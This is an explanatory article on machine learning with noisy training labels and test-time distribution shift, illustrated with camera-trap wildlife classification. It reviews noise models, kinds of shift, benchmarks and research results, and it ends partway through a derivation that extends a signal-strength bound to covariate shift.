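# Noisy Training Labels and Distribution Shift: Why They Are Studied Separately and How to Handle Both

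## What are training-label noise and test-time distribution shift?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. In supervised learning, it learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. Label noise means that some of those training labels are wrong. Distribution shift means that the data the classifier receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. Label noise is present before training begins, while distribution shift usually appears only after deployment. Many real systems have both problems.

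In wildlife monitoring, for example, ecologists set up motion-triggered cameras, known as camera traps, across a reserve. Volunteers on a website record which animal each photo shows, or that the frame is empty. A model trained on those records then sorts photos from cameras at new sites, where nobody has labelled anything yet.

The volunteers sometimes name the wrong species or miss an animal altogether. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* reports that single volunteers were right about 85% of the time on Snapshot Serengeti, a project of this kind in Tanzania. Combining several volunteers' answers for each photo raised accuracy to 97.9%, slightly above the 96.6% for single experts. So about 15% of a model's training labels are wrong if the project keeps one answer per photo, and about 2% if it pools them. Accuracy also varies by place.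 *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports 93.5% accuracy for the pooled answers of a similar project, AmazonCam Tambopata.

Experts also introduce label errors. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, notes that some ecologists give every photo in a burst the same label, so an empty frame can be labelled as an antelope. The paper also lists differences between cameras in lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each species appears.

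### Splitting the data distribution in two

Write X for the input (a photo) and Y for its correct label. The distribution of the data then splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which photos appear and how often, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given photo. P(Y|X) assigns nearly all the probability to "zebra" for a sharp daylight picture of a zebra, but spreads it over several species for a dark blur.

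Label noise leaves the distribution of photos, P(X), unchanged but replaces P(Y|X) with P(Ỹ|X), where Ỹ is the label the volunteer recorded. The training data then come from P(X) P(Ỹ|X). The most common distribution shifts instead change P(X) at test time, or change the mix of groups that make up the data. A wildlife model with both problems learns from P_train(X) P(Ỹ|X) but has to perform on P_test(X) P(Y|X), so both factors differ between training and testing. *AUGLOSS* (Otstot, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the two problems in these terms, and *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) goes further by treating the noise as a kind of shift.

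### Types of label noise

The standard description of noise is the noise transition matrix T. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the recorded label j:

T_ij = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i)

Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. The noise rate η is the share of all training labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 training methods, distinguishes the types of noise by the pattern of the matrix's entries.

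Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over the other classes. With c classes, every diagonal entry is 1 − η and every other entry is η/(c − 1). For three classes and η = 0.2, that means 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else.

In asymmetric noise, some confusions are likelier than others. Volunteers mix up wildebeest and buffalo far more often than they overlook either animal. A matrix with the same noise rate of 0.2 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

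| True class | Recorded as wildebeest | Recorded as buffalo | Recorded as empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildebeest | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Buffalo | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Empty | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Volunteers label 800 of 1,000 wildebeest photos correctly, 180 as buffalo and 20 as empty. The bottom row reflects the habit of labelling whole bursts at once. In real data the diagonal entries usually differ from class to class, and η is then the average error rate across classes, weighted by how common each class is.

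The matrix also shows what a model learns if it copies the recorded labels faithfully. The probability of recording label j for a photo x is

P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σ_i T_ij P(Y = i | x)

A hazy photo shows a wildebeest with probability 0.7 and a buffalo with probability 0.3. The chance that a volunteer labels it "wildebeest" is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.614, and the chance of "buffalo" is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.366. Wildebeest is still the more likely label, but the gap between the two probabilities has shrunk from 0.40 to about 0.25.

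In instance-dependent noise, the error probabilities depend on the photo x, so the matrix T becomes T(x). A wildebeest ten metres away at noon almost always gets the right label. For one on the horizon at dusk, the top row of T(x) might be 0.40, 0.55, 0.05. Most volunteers would then write "buffalo", and gathering more answers of the same kind would only make the wrong label look better supported.

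Most real noise is of this last kind. Song and colleagues cite a statistical test on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from online shops, which put the probability that its label errors are independent of the image below 10 to the power of −21,250. Most of the methods in their survey still assume that errors don't depend on the image, because that case is much easier to model.

### Types of distribution shift

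**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. The old cameras stood in woodland and the new one faces open grass, so the photos look different, but the correct label for any given photo does not change.

**Label shift** changes how common the classes are, P(Y), while the photos within each class, P(X|Y), stay the same. Suppose wildebeest outnumber buffalo four to one at the old sites, and the ratio is reversed at the new site. If a dark shape in a photo fits both species equally well, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 that it is a wildebeest at the old sites and 0.2 at the new one. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) for ambiguous photos, even though every label is correct.

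In **subpopulation shift**, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. Koh and colleagues write the data as a weighted mixture, P = Σ_d q_d P_d, where each P_d is the distribution of one group and the weights q_d differ between training and test. For example, suppose 90% of the training photos are from daytime and 10% from night, and the new camera produces half of each. The model has seen both kinds of photo, but the share of night photos, which it has seen least, rises from 10% to 50%.

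In **domain shift**, the test data include groups that are absent from the training data. Researchers call these groups domains, and they can be cameras, hospitals or countries. Domain generalization is the task of training a model on several domains so that it does well on one it has never seen. In the wildlife part of WILDS, models are trained on photos from 243 cameras and tested on photos from 48 others.

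Moving to a new place usually produces more than one of these shifts at once. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) took CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and fitted it to African camera-trap photos using a small set of added layers. It scored 84.77% on African photos and 16.17% on American ones. The animals differ between the two continents as well as the backgrounds and lighting, so covariate shift alone cannot account for the drop. Shifts also occur over time at the same site. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed cameras for at least six months each and found marked changes in both background and species mix at individual sites.

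### Training a classifier and scoring it

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the model f that makes the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

R(f) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), ỹ_i)

The loss ℓ penalizes the model for disagreeing with the recorded label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 3.9 when it is 0.02. If a volunteer has recorded a wildebeest as a buffalo, a model that correctly recognizes the wildebeest incurs a high loss, and further training pushes it towards the volunteer's mistake.

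A big enough network eventually fits every training label, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation, and Song and colleagues report that deep networks can do it at any noise rate. The training loss then falls to nearly zero and can no longer be used to estimate how many labels were wrong.

ERM also takes no account of why a feature predicts the label. If most of the buffalo photos come from one camera beside a waterhole, muddy water predicts "buffalo" in the training data but not at the next site. Such a feature is called spurious. Koh and colleagues suspect that their wildlife models link particular species to particular locations in roughly this way.

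The discussion below uses three accuracy scores. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on correctly labelled test data from the training distribution, such as new photos from the old cameras. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on data from a different distribution, such as photos from new cameras. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, and a group is often a class combined with a background. A model that gets 95% of 900 daytime photos right and 60% of 100 night photos has an average accuracy of 91.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%. In a real example, a model that identifies types of land use from the satellite images in WILDS reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

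The choice of score can hide the effect of a shift. In the wildlife data of WILDS, a standard image network trained with ERM had an accuracy of 75.7% ID and 71.6% OOD, a drop of only 4.1 points. However, about a third of the photos are empty, and a few common species make up many of the rest. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer macro F1, which scores each species separately for missed animals and false alarms and weights all species equally. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 ID to 31.0 OOD. The test labels also contain errors, at similar rates for old and new cameras, so the gap is better evidence about the shift than either score is about the model's true accuracy.

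### Datasets that recur in this research

| Dataset | What it contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | The 50,000 small training pictures of CIFAR-10 (ten classes, such as cat and ship), with labels from paid online workers | Human label noise |
| CIFAR-10-C | The CIFAR-10 test pictures under 15 artificial corruptions, such as fog and blur, at five strengths | Covariate shift |
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits whose colour goes with the label in training but not in the test data | A spurious feature |
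| Waterbirds | Water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, mostly matching in training | Subpopulation shift with a spurious background |
| CelebA | Portraits of celebrities, usually for telling blond hair from other hair; blond men are rare | Subpopulation shift |
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes | Domain shift in style |
| VLCS | Photos of the same classes from four older collections | Domain shift in environment |
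| Office-Home | Everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and photos | Domain shift in style |
| TerraIncognita | Camera-trap photos, with each location as a domain | Domain shift in location |

CIFAR-10N comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which found human errors harder to deal with than artificial ones. The noise rate in CIFAR-10N is about 9%, 18% or 40%, depending on which set of the workers' labels a researcher picks. The last four datasets belong to DomainBed, a test suite for domain generalization that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. Researchers using DomainBed usually train on all domains but one and test on the one left out. The sorting into style and environment follows *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). TerraIncognita is based on *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), an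 early demonstration, using twenty camera traps, that animal classifiers do badly at new locations.

### How large the two problems are

The most quoted estimate of label noise is a range of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels, from the 2020 survey by Song and colleagues. Otstot and colleagues apply this range to public image datasets in general, which overstates the problem. The low figure comes from ANIMAL-10N, a collection of online pictures of ten easily confused animals, and the high figure comes from Clothing1M. Researchers use both datasets because they are noisy. Song and colleagues put the noise rate close to zero for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes.

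The usual benchmark for distribution shift is ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced both in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They measured an error of 23.9% on clean ImageNet photos for ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Its error on the corrupted photos is about 61%, going by the accuracy of 39.2% in Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Otstot and colleagues give this error as 76%, but that figure expresses ResNet-50's errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an older network. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, report a similar rise, from 22% to 64%, for the models of that time. The gap was already closing in 2020, when Schneider and colleagues reduced the error on corrupted photos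 to about 30% by using a larger network, training it on more varied images and adjusting it to the corrupted photos.

Far more training data has not solved the problem at real camera sites. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a recent model that can identify over 800,000 species, without training it on those sites. They made the task easier by giving it a list of the species expected at each camera. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. They say that predicting which of these groups a new camera will resemble is still an open problem.

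## Why are the two problems usually studied separately?

Researchers who study both label noise and distribution shift say that most studies address only one. Otstot and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier studies mostly developed solutions for "only one problem at a time". Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, call the two "popular, but rather isolated research areas". Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, still describe the overlap between spurious features and label noise as "largely overlooked".

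All these authors are presenting methods for both problems, so they have an interest in making the research gap look wide. A small literature does treat the problems together. Lu and Wang write that no existing method makes domain-generalization methods work on noisy labels, but their own review lists a 2024 method for domain generalization with noisy labels, designed for diagnosing machine faults. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025) also combines a noise detector with existing domain-generalization methods. Jo and colleagues name two earlier methods for their own combination of problems.

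The papers document how the two fields differ in their assumptions, their tests and the information their methods need. The claim that these differences caused the separation is a plausible inference, but the papers don't show it.

### What each field assumes

Noisy-label research usually assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. The theory of robust loss functions shows where this assumption comes in. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, start from correctly labelled data with C classes. With probability p, they replace an example's label with one drawn at random from all C classes. The inputs stay as they were. The expected loss of a model f on the noisy data is then

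R_noisy(f) = (1 − p) R_clean(f) + (p/C) E[Σ_k ℓ(f(x), k)]

The last term adds up the loss over every possible label k. For some loss functions, called symmetric, this sum is the same whatever the model predicts. The term then doesn't affect which model minimizes the noisy loss, so as long as p is below 1, that model also minimizes the clean loss.

One example is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives the label. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The losses for the three possible labels are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to 2. The losses also add up to 2 if the model gives each class a probability of one third. With cross-entropy, the losses add up to 4.8 for the first prediction and 3.3 for the second, so random labels push the model towards less confident predictions.

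However, R_clean is an average over the training inputs. If those are woodland photos, the result guarantees nothing about photos of open grass, because the best model for woodland photos may not be the best for open grass.

Research on distribution shift, conversely, assumes that the training labels are correct. The usual definition of subpopulation shift, as Jo and colleagues give it, requires the distribution of inputs and labels within each group to stay the same between training and test. Wrong training labels break this condition. If volunteers mislabel 30% of the night photos in the training set, the distribution of inputs and labels for night photos will differ from that in a correctly labelled test set. Jo and colleagues therefore add a noise rate for each group to the definition. Lu and Wang do much the same for domain generalization, adding the possibility of wrong training labels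 to the standard definition.

Surveys also treat the two problems separately. The 2024 review by Li and colleagues, intended to bring together research on changing data, compares ten subfields, from domain adaptation to continual learning, but does not include learning from noisy labels.

The two fields also use the term "out-of-distribution" differently. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for training images that belong to none of the known classes, such as a tractor in a collection of animal photos. In shift research, it usually refers to test data. A search for "label noise" and "out-of-distribution" will therefore return some papers that don't study shift at test time.

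### How each field tests its methods

Otstot and colleagues describe the standard test in each field. For label noise, researchers train on noisy labels and test on clean ones. For distribution shift, they train on clean images and test on altered ones. Each test leaves out the other problem:

| Research on | Training labels | Test inputs | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Partly wrong | Similar to the training inputs | ID accuracy |
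| Distribution shift | Treated as correct | Different from the training inputs | OOD or worst-group accuracy |
| Both problems | Partly wrong | Similar and different | ID and OOD accuracy |

Wang and colleagues checked whether methods had been evaluated on in-distribution data, on out-of-distribution data and with noisy training labels. They found that the benchmarks for earlier methods covered at most two of the three.

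Recent noisy-label papers mostly fit this description. Lemire Paquin and colleagues, writing in June 2026, tested their loss functions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, and on versions of both with human labeling errors. The test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images. Only one experiment came close to testing shift. In it, they trained models on WebVision, a noisy collection of web images, and tested them on both WebVision and ImageNet. All eight loss functions scored 2.4 to 5.4 points lower on ImageNet than on WebVision. The ranking also changed slightly. The SCE loss beat the ANL-CE loss on WebVision by 68.0% to 67.4%, but lost to it on ImageNet by 62.6% to 65.0%. In their discussion, they do not treat these results as evidence about shift.

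Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) even used the tools of shift research to create label noise in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They applied the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-10 images, had four trained classifiers label the corrupted images, and used the classifiers' mistakes as realistic label noise. Together with similar sets for handwritten digits and tabular data, they produced 90 noise settings.

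Islam and colleagues tested the trained models only on clean images. In some runs the models had trained on the corrupted images, so the inputs shifted from corrupted to clean, the reverse of the usual direction. At noise rates of 10% to 22%, the accuracy of ordinary training in these runs differed by less than two points from its accuracy when trained on clean images with the same wrong labels. These runs are a mild combination of label noise and covariate shift, but they don't show how the models would handle fog or blur in use.

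Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirm in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* that researchers typically judge noisy-label methods by their accuracy on clean test images of the known classes. The paper adds a test of whether a trained model can recognize images that belong to none of its classes. It measures this by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing.

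On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, ProMix had the highest accuracy, 79.3%, but its AUC on images very unlike the training data was 63.9%. UNICON was slightly less accurate, at 77.6%, but had a much higher AUC of 76.1%. These figures come from single runs, and the pattern did not hold on a noisy set of food photos, where one method came first on both measures.

Detecting unfamiliar classes is a different task from classifying familiar ones under shift, so these results do not determine OOD accuracy. They do show that ID accuracy can be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in use. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) argues that the mismatch arises because noisy-label methods are designed to correct predicted probabilities within the training distribution, while detection depends on features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

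For shift research, the main evidence is Wang and colleagues' reading of the literature. They list several well-known domain-generalization methods that researchers evaluated without considering label noise, including SWAD (2021), SAGM (2023) and ERM++ (2025). They also found a few papers that report both ID and OOD accuracy, but none of these examines label noise. Because they give examples rather than a count, the share of shift papers that test noisy labels is unknown.

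### What extra information the methods need

Many noisy-label methods need information about the label errors. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating the noise transition matrix accurately requires either prior knowledge or a subset of well-labelled data. Several methods that select low-loss examples need a person to set the share to keep. A sensible share depends on the noise rate, which is hard to estimate for a collection such as WebVision.

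Methods for distribution shift need information about where the data came from or which group each example belongs to. According to Jo and colleagues, early methods against spurious features required a group label for every training example, while many later ones need group labels only for a small validation set. Their own method uses validation examples with both correct class labels and group labels. Other methods need a different kind of annotation. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), an annotator spent just over four hours marking which parts of 287 Waterbirds images showed the bird.

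Domain labels can be much easier to get than an estimate of how many class labels are wrong. A camera-trap project usually knows which camera took each photo, so it already has domain labels. To estimate how many class labels are wrong, experts have to check a sample by hand.

Few public datasets have both known label errors and multiple domains. CIFAR-10N has noisy and correct labels for every image but isn't divided into domains, while PACS has domains but no second set of labels that would reveal its errors. Researchers who want to study both problems can create one of them artificially. Otstot and colleagues trained models on noisy labels and tested them on corrupted images, and Wang and colleagues added wrong labels to existing distribution-shift benchmarks.

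### What a joint test costs

Testing every type of noise with every type of shift takes many training runs. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared ten loss functions on two datasets, each with clean labels and six kinds or levels of noise, and ran everything three times, for a total of 420 training runs. The same comparison on PACS would need a separate set of runs for each of the four styles left out of training. Wang and colleagues tested 12 methods and 20 combinations of methods, using seven datasets in all.

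None of these papers gives limited compute as its reason for leaving out the other problem, and limited compute can explain only part of the gap. Training uses most of the compute. Once a model has learned from noisy CIFAR-10 labels, researchers can test it on all 75 versions of the CIFAR-10-C test set without retraining it. Limited compute is therefore a good reason not to run a complete grid of experiments, but a weak one for reporting no OOD accuracy at all.

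Wang and colleagues suggest another reason why few researchers have proposed joint methods. A wrongly labelled photo and a correctly labelled photo in an unfamiliar style can have almost the same loss, which makes it hard to remove the first and keep the second.

### Where the two problems already meet

Some research has combined the two problems for years. Wang and colleagues cite six papers from 2019 to 2025 on domain adaptation with noisy labels. In domain adaptation, the model also has access to data from the setting where it will be used.

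Another exception comes from drug discovery, where a common task is to predict whether a molecule binds strongly to a protein. *DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds a benchmark for this task from ChEMBL, a public database of measurements taken largely from journal articles. Some entries have unit errors, some give only a limit such as "greater than 10", and some don't make clear which protein the molecule acted on.

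Ji and colleagues sorted the data into three noise levels. The strictest includes only exact or approximate values with the highest confidence about the protein, while the loosest has no confidence requirement and also includes values reported only as limits. They then split the data so that the test molecules differed from the training molecules in laboratory experiment, core structure or size. Combining the three noise levels with four types of measurement and these three ways of splitting gave 36 datasets for one version of the task. A second version, which includes information about the protein, allows two more ways of splitting and gave another 60 datasets, making 96 in total.

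Ji and colleagues tested ERM and five methods from research on distribution shift, but no method designed specifically for noisy labels. On the cleanest data, split by experiment, ERM's AUC fell from 89.6% on familiar experiments to 72.0% on new ones. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one.) None of the five shift methods did better than ERM on the new experiments. Ji and colleagues left combining noise methods with shift methods to future work. Wang and colleagues tested such combinations on images in 2025.

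The benchmarks that shift researchers regularly use also contain label noise, sometimes on purpose. Colored MNIST, which Li and colleagues list as a shift dataset, has 25% of its labels flipped by design. The shape of a digit therefore predicts the recorded label only 75% of the time, less often than its colour does in the training data. The test labels are flipped at the same rate, so even a model that uses only shape scores about 75%.

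Waterbirds probably contains wrong labels too, though the evidence is indirect. According to *ExMap* (2024), Waterbirds takes its images from CUB, a collection of bird photos labelled by species, and groups the species into water birds and land birds. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version of CUB that leaves out 119 training photos and 133 test photos because their true species is not in the dataset.

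Many such errors don't change the class in Waterbirds. A mallard labelled as a gadwall is still a water bird, but a tern labelled as a swallow becomes a land bird. Bird and background match in 95% of the images, so the groups in which they don't match are small, and a few wrong labels there could noticeably affect worst-group accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also treat PACS and VLCS as datasets with natural label noise, so researchers who train on them without mentioning noise are studying both problems without measuring the noise.

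### Is it better to study one problem at a time?

Isolating one variable makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If a model trained on noisy labels fails at a new camera, researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether to check the labels or collect more varied photos. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that varies the class proportions and the pixel noise in the training data but uses the same test set "to isolate the impact of training distribution mismatch".

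One of DrugOOD's comparisons lacks such control because the noisiest dataset has 568,556 molecules and the cleanest has 95,236. The extra data may help a model while the extra errors harm it, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

It makes sense to study the two problems together because many systems face both. Lu and Wang give the example of medicine, where scanners and patients vary and even professional clinicians sometimes make the wrong diagnosis. Experiments on one problem alone can't show whether noise does more or less damage under shift. They would be enough if the two effects simply added up. For example, if noise alone lowered accuracy by 10 points and shift alone lowered it by 20, the two together would lower it by 30.

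Researchers can keep the experiment controlled and still check for this by testing all four combinations: with and without noise, and with and without shift. Wang and colleagues' results on TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset, contain such a comparison of SAGM and ERM++. The noise consists of artificial confusions between particular classes:

| Accuracy (%) | SAGM | ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar locations, no added noise | 86.7 | 85.9 |
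| Familiar locations, 20% noise | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| New locations, no added noise | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| New locations, 20% noise | 40.4 | 45.0 |

Doing well on noisy labels and distribution shift separately doesn't guarantee doing well on both together. SAGM wins the usual noisy-label test, on familiar locations with 20% noise, and the usual shift test, on new locations with no added noise. Anyone who ran only those two tests would choose SAGM, but ERM++ is 4.6 points better when both problems are present. This reversal doesn't occur everywhere. With 40% noise, the two methods are almost level at new locations, and on Office-Home ERM++ is ahead in every comparison.

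## Can both problems be described as one mismatch between training and test data?

Both problems can be described as one mismatch by treating training and test data as two distributions that differ in both P(X) and P(Y|X). The mismatch hurts a classifier on inputs whose most likely label differs between the two distributions, and the amount of harm depends on how often those inputs occur at test time. Researchers first worked this out for noisy labels alone, with P(X) the same in training and test data.

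### Label noise as posterior drift

In domain adaptation, the source is the distribution a model learns from, and the target is the distribution it is used on. Zhu and colleagues treat the noisy data as the source and correctly labelled data as the target. The two differ only in the posterior, P(Y|X), a difference called posterior drift.

Posterior drift covers exactly the same cases as the noise transition matrix, so any change in the posterior can be described as label noise. Suppose volunteers record a certain photo as wildebeest with probability 0.6, as buffalo with 0.3 and as empty with 0.1. A matrix with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in every row produces those probabilities, whatever the photo really shows.

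### Relative signal strength

A classifier only has to name the likeliest class. Wrong labels do lasting damage if they change which class that is, and they slow learning down if they shrink its lead. Zhu and colleagues measure both effects for each input separately. Let p_i(x) be the probability that the correct label of x is class i, and p̃_i(x) the probability that the recorded label is class i. The relative signal strength is

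M(x) = min_j [max_i p̃_i(x) − p̃_j(x)] / [max_i p_i(x) − p_j(x)]

The numerator is the gap between class j and the leading class in the recorded labels, and the denominator is the same gap in the correct labels. The minimum is the ratio for the class whose gap has shrunk most. A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite.

In Zhu and colleagues' example, the correct label is certainly class 2, so the correct probabilities are 0, 1 and 0, while the recorded labels have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3 for class 1, (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0) = 0.5 for class 3, and 0/0 for class 2. The signal strength is the smallest of these, 0.3.

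The same calculation works for the hazy photo and the wildebeest at dusk from the first section:

| Input | Correct-label probabilities | Recorded-label probabilities | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' example | 0, 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hazy photo, probably a wildebeest | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.614, 0.366, 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Wildebeest on the horizon at dusk | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0 |

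The dusk photo has a signal strength of zero because most volunteers write "buffalo". If the correct and recorded labels each have a single most likely class, the signal strength is zero exactly when those classes differ.

A general measure of distance between distributions can rank noise differently from a measure of signal. Zhu and colleagues compare two noisy versions of the correct probabilities 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. The first, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, swaps the two unlikely classes. The second, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, changes every probability only a little. The second version is much closer to the correct probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance (0.03 against 0.32). But the first has slightly more signal, 0.69 against 0.67, because the leading class keeps more of its lead over its nearest rival.

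### From signal strength to a guarantee

Call a model's error rate minus the lowest error rate any classifier could reach its excess error. For every model and every threshold κ above zero, Zhu and colleagues prove an "oracle inequality":

excess error on correct labels ≤ P(M(X) ≤ κ) + (1/κ) × excess error on recorded labels

The proof bounds the loss on each photo. If the model picks class j, its loss is max_i p_i − p_j on the correct labels and max_i p̃_i − p̃_j on the recorded ones. Where the signal strength exceeds κ, the first loss is at most the second divided by κ, by the definition of M. On the other photos this bound isn't guaranteed, but the loss on one photo can't exceed 1, so these photos together add at most their share of the data to the average loss. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

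Suppose 2% of photos have a signal strength of 0.3 or less, and the model's error on recorded labels is 1.5 points above the minimum. Its excess error on correct labels is then at most 0.02 + 0.015/0.3 = 0.07, or 7 points. Lowering κ, which is 0.3 here, shrinks the first term but increases the second. The inequality holds for every κ, so the tightest bound comes from the κ that gives the smallest total.

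More data can shrink the second term, but no method can remove the first for every problem. To see why, put a share ε of the data on a single photo that volunteers always record as "wildebeest", while its correct label could be any of K classes. The training data look identical in all K cases, so the best a method can do is guess, and a guess is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time. With n training examples, this gives a minimax lower bound, meaning a floor on the worst-case excess error of even the best method:

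(K − 1)/K × ε + a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n)

Ordinary ERM, which ignores the noise, comes close to this lower bound. Its expected excess error is at most ε plus a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where V measures how rich the family of models is. With ten classes and ε = 5%, the unavoidable error is 4.5 points, and ERM's upper bound is 5 points plus the second term. The half-point gap arises because a method that could identify the weak-signal photos could guess at random on them, but ERM can't identify them.

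"Nearly optimal" here refers only to the worst case among all problems with a given ε and κ, for a learner who knows nothing else about the noise. A researcher who knows that one fixed transition matrix applies to every photo can use it to recover the correct probabilities if the matrix is invertible. The theorem also assumes that ERM searches a limited family of classifiers that includes the best one for the noisy data. For a network large enough to fit every training label, V is so large that the bound gives little information about the network's error.

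### When noise does no lasting harm

If every input's most likely class is the same under the recorded labels as under the correct ones, the irreducible error disappears and ERM on noisy labels eventually does as well as ERM on clean labels. Zhu and colleagues call such a problem immune. When each input has only one possible correct label, immunity requires only that the diagonal entry of T(x) be the largest in its row.

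That isn't enough for ambiguous photos. The example matrix in the first section has 0.80 all along its diagonal, but volunteers record 15% of empty frames as wildebeest. If a photo is empty with probability 0.52 and shows a wildebeest with probability 0.48, the recorded label is "wildebeest" with probability 0.48 × 0.80 + 0.52 × 0.15 = 0.462 and "empty" with probability 0.48 × 0.02 + 0.52 × 0.80 = 0.426. The noise has changed the most likely class from empty to wildebeest. Zhu and colleagues prove that the only noise that is harmless for every possible set of correct probabilities is symmetric at each input, with a noise rate below (K − 1)/K that may vary from input to input.

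With ten classes, that limit is 90% wrong labels. In their 2024 experiments on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, a small network reached 84.9% accuracy with 85% symmetric noise. Accuracy fell to 9.1% at 90% noise, where the recorded label carries no information.

### The result on human label errors

Zhu and colleagues turned the theory into a two-step recipe. They took features from a network that had never seen the noisy labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the recorded labels as if all of them were right. The features came from DINOv2, a large image network that learned without labels. ProMix was the strongest of the four specialized noisy-label methods in their comparison:

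| Test accuracy (%), 2024 | Linear classifier on DINOv2 | ProMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, about 9% wrong labels | 98.69 | 97.65 |
| CIFAR-10N, about 40% wrong labels | 95.71 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR-100N, the version with 100 classes | 83.17 | 73.79 |

Much of the recipe's accuracy comes from the features. With features that a ResNet-50 learned from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the same recipe scored 87.84% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, well below ProMix. Even with DINOv2, a noise-robust loss raised accuracy on those labels from 95.71% to 96.66%, so ignoring the noise wasn't always best. The recipe also depends on keeping the features fixed. When Zhu and colleagues then trained all the weights of a smaller DINOv2, accuracy on the noisiest labels fell from 91.1% to 67.4%, although the same step helped with clean labels.

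They also compared a classifier trained on the correct labels with one trained on the noisiest labels to estimate where the signal vanishes. They estimated that this region covers no more than about 4% of the data, even though 40% of the labels were wrong. That would explain why the simple recipe works so well, but the estimate is for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, not for shifted ones.

### Letting the inputs shift too

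The 2024 inequality uses the same distribution of photos on both sides, but under covariate shift, the error on recorded labels is averaged over training photos and the error that matters over test photos. The extension below is derived from the photo-by-photo step of the proof, which still holds because it doesn't depend on how common each photo is.

Weak-signal photos again lose at most 1 each, so they contribute at most their share of the *test* data. For the remaining photos, the loss on correct labels is still at most the loss on recorded labels divided by κ, but each photo now counts as often as it occurs at test time. Let r be the largest ratio of test frequency to training frequency among these strong-signal photos. Replacing the test average with the training average then costs at most a factor of r:

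test excess error ≤ P_test(M(X) ≤ κ) + (r/κ) × excess error on recorded training labels

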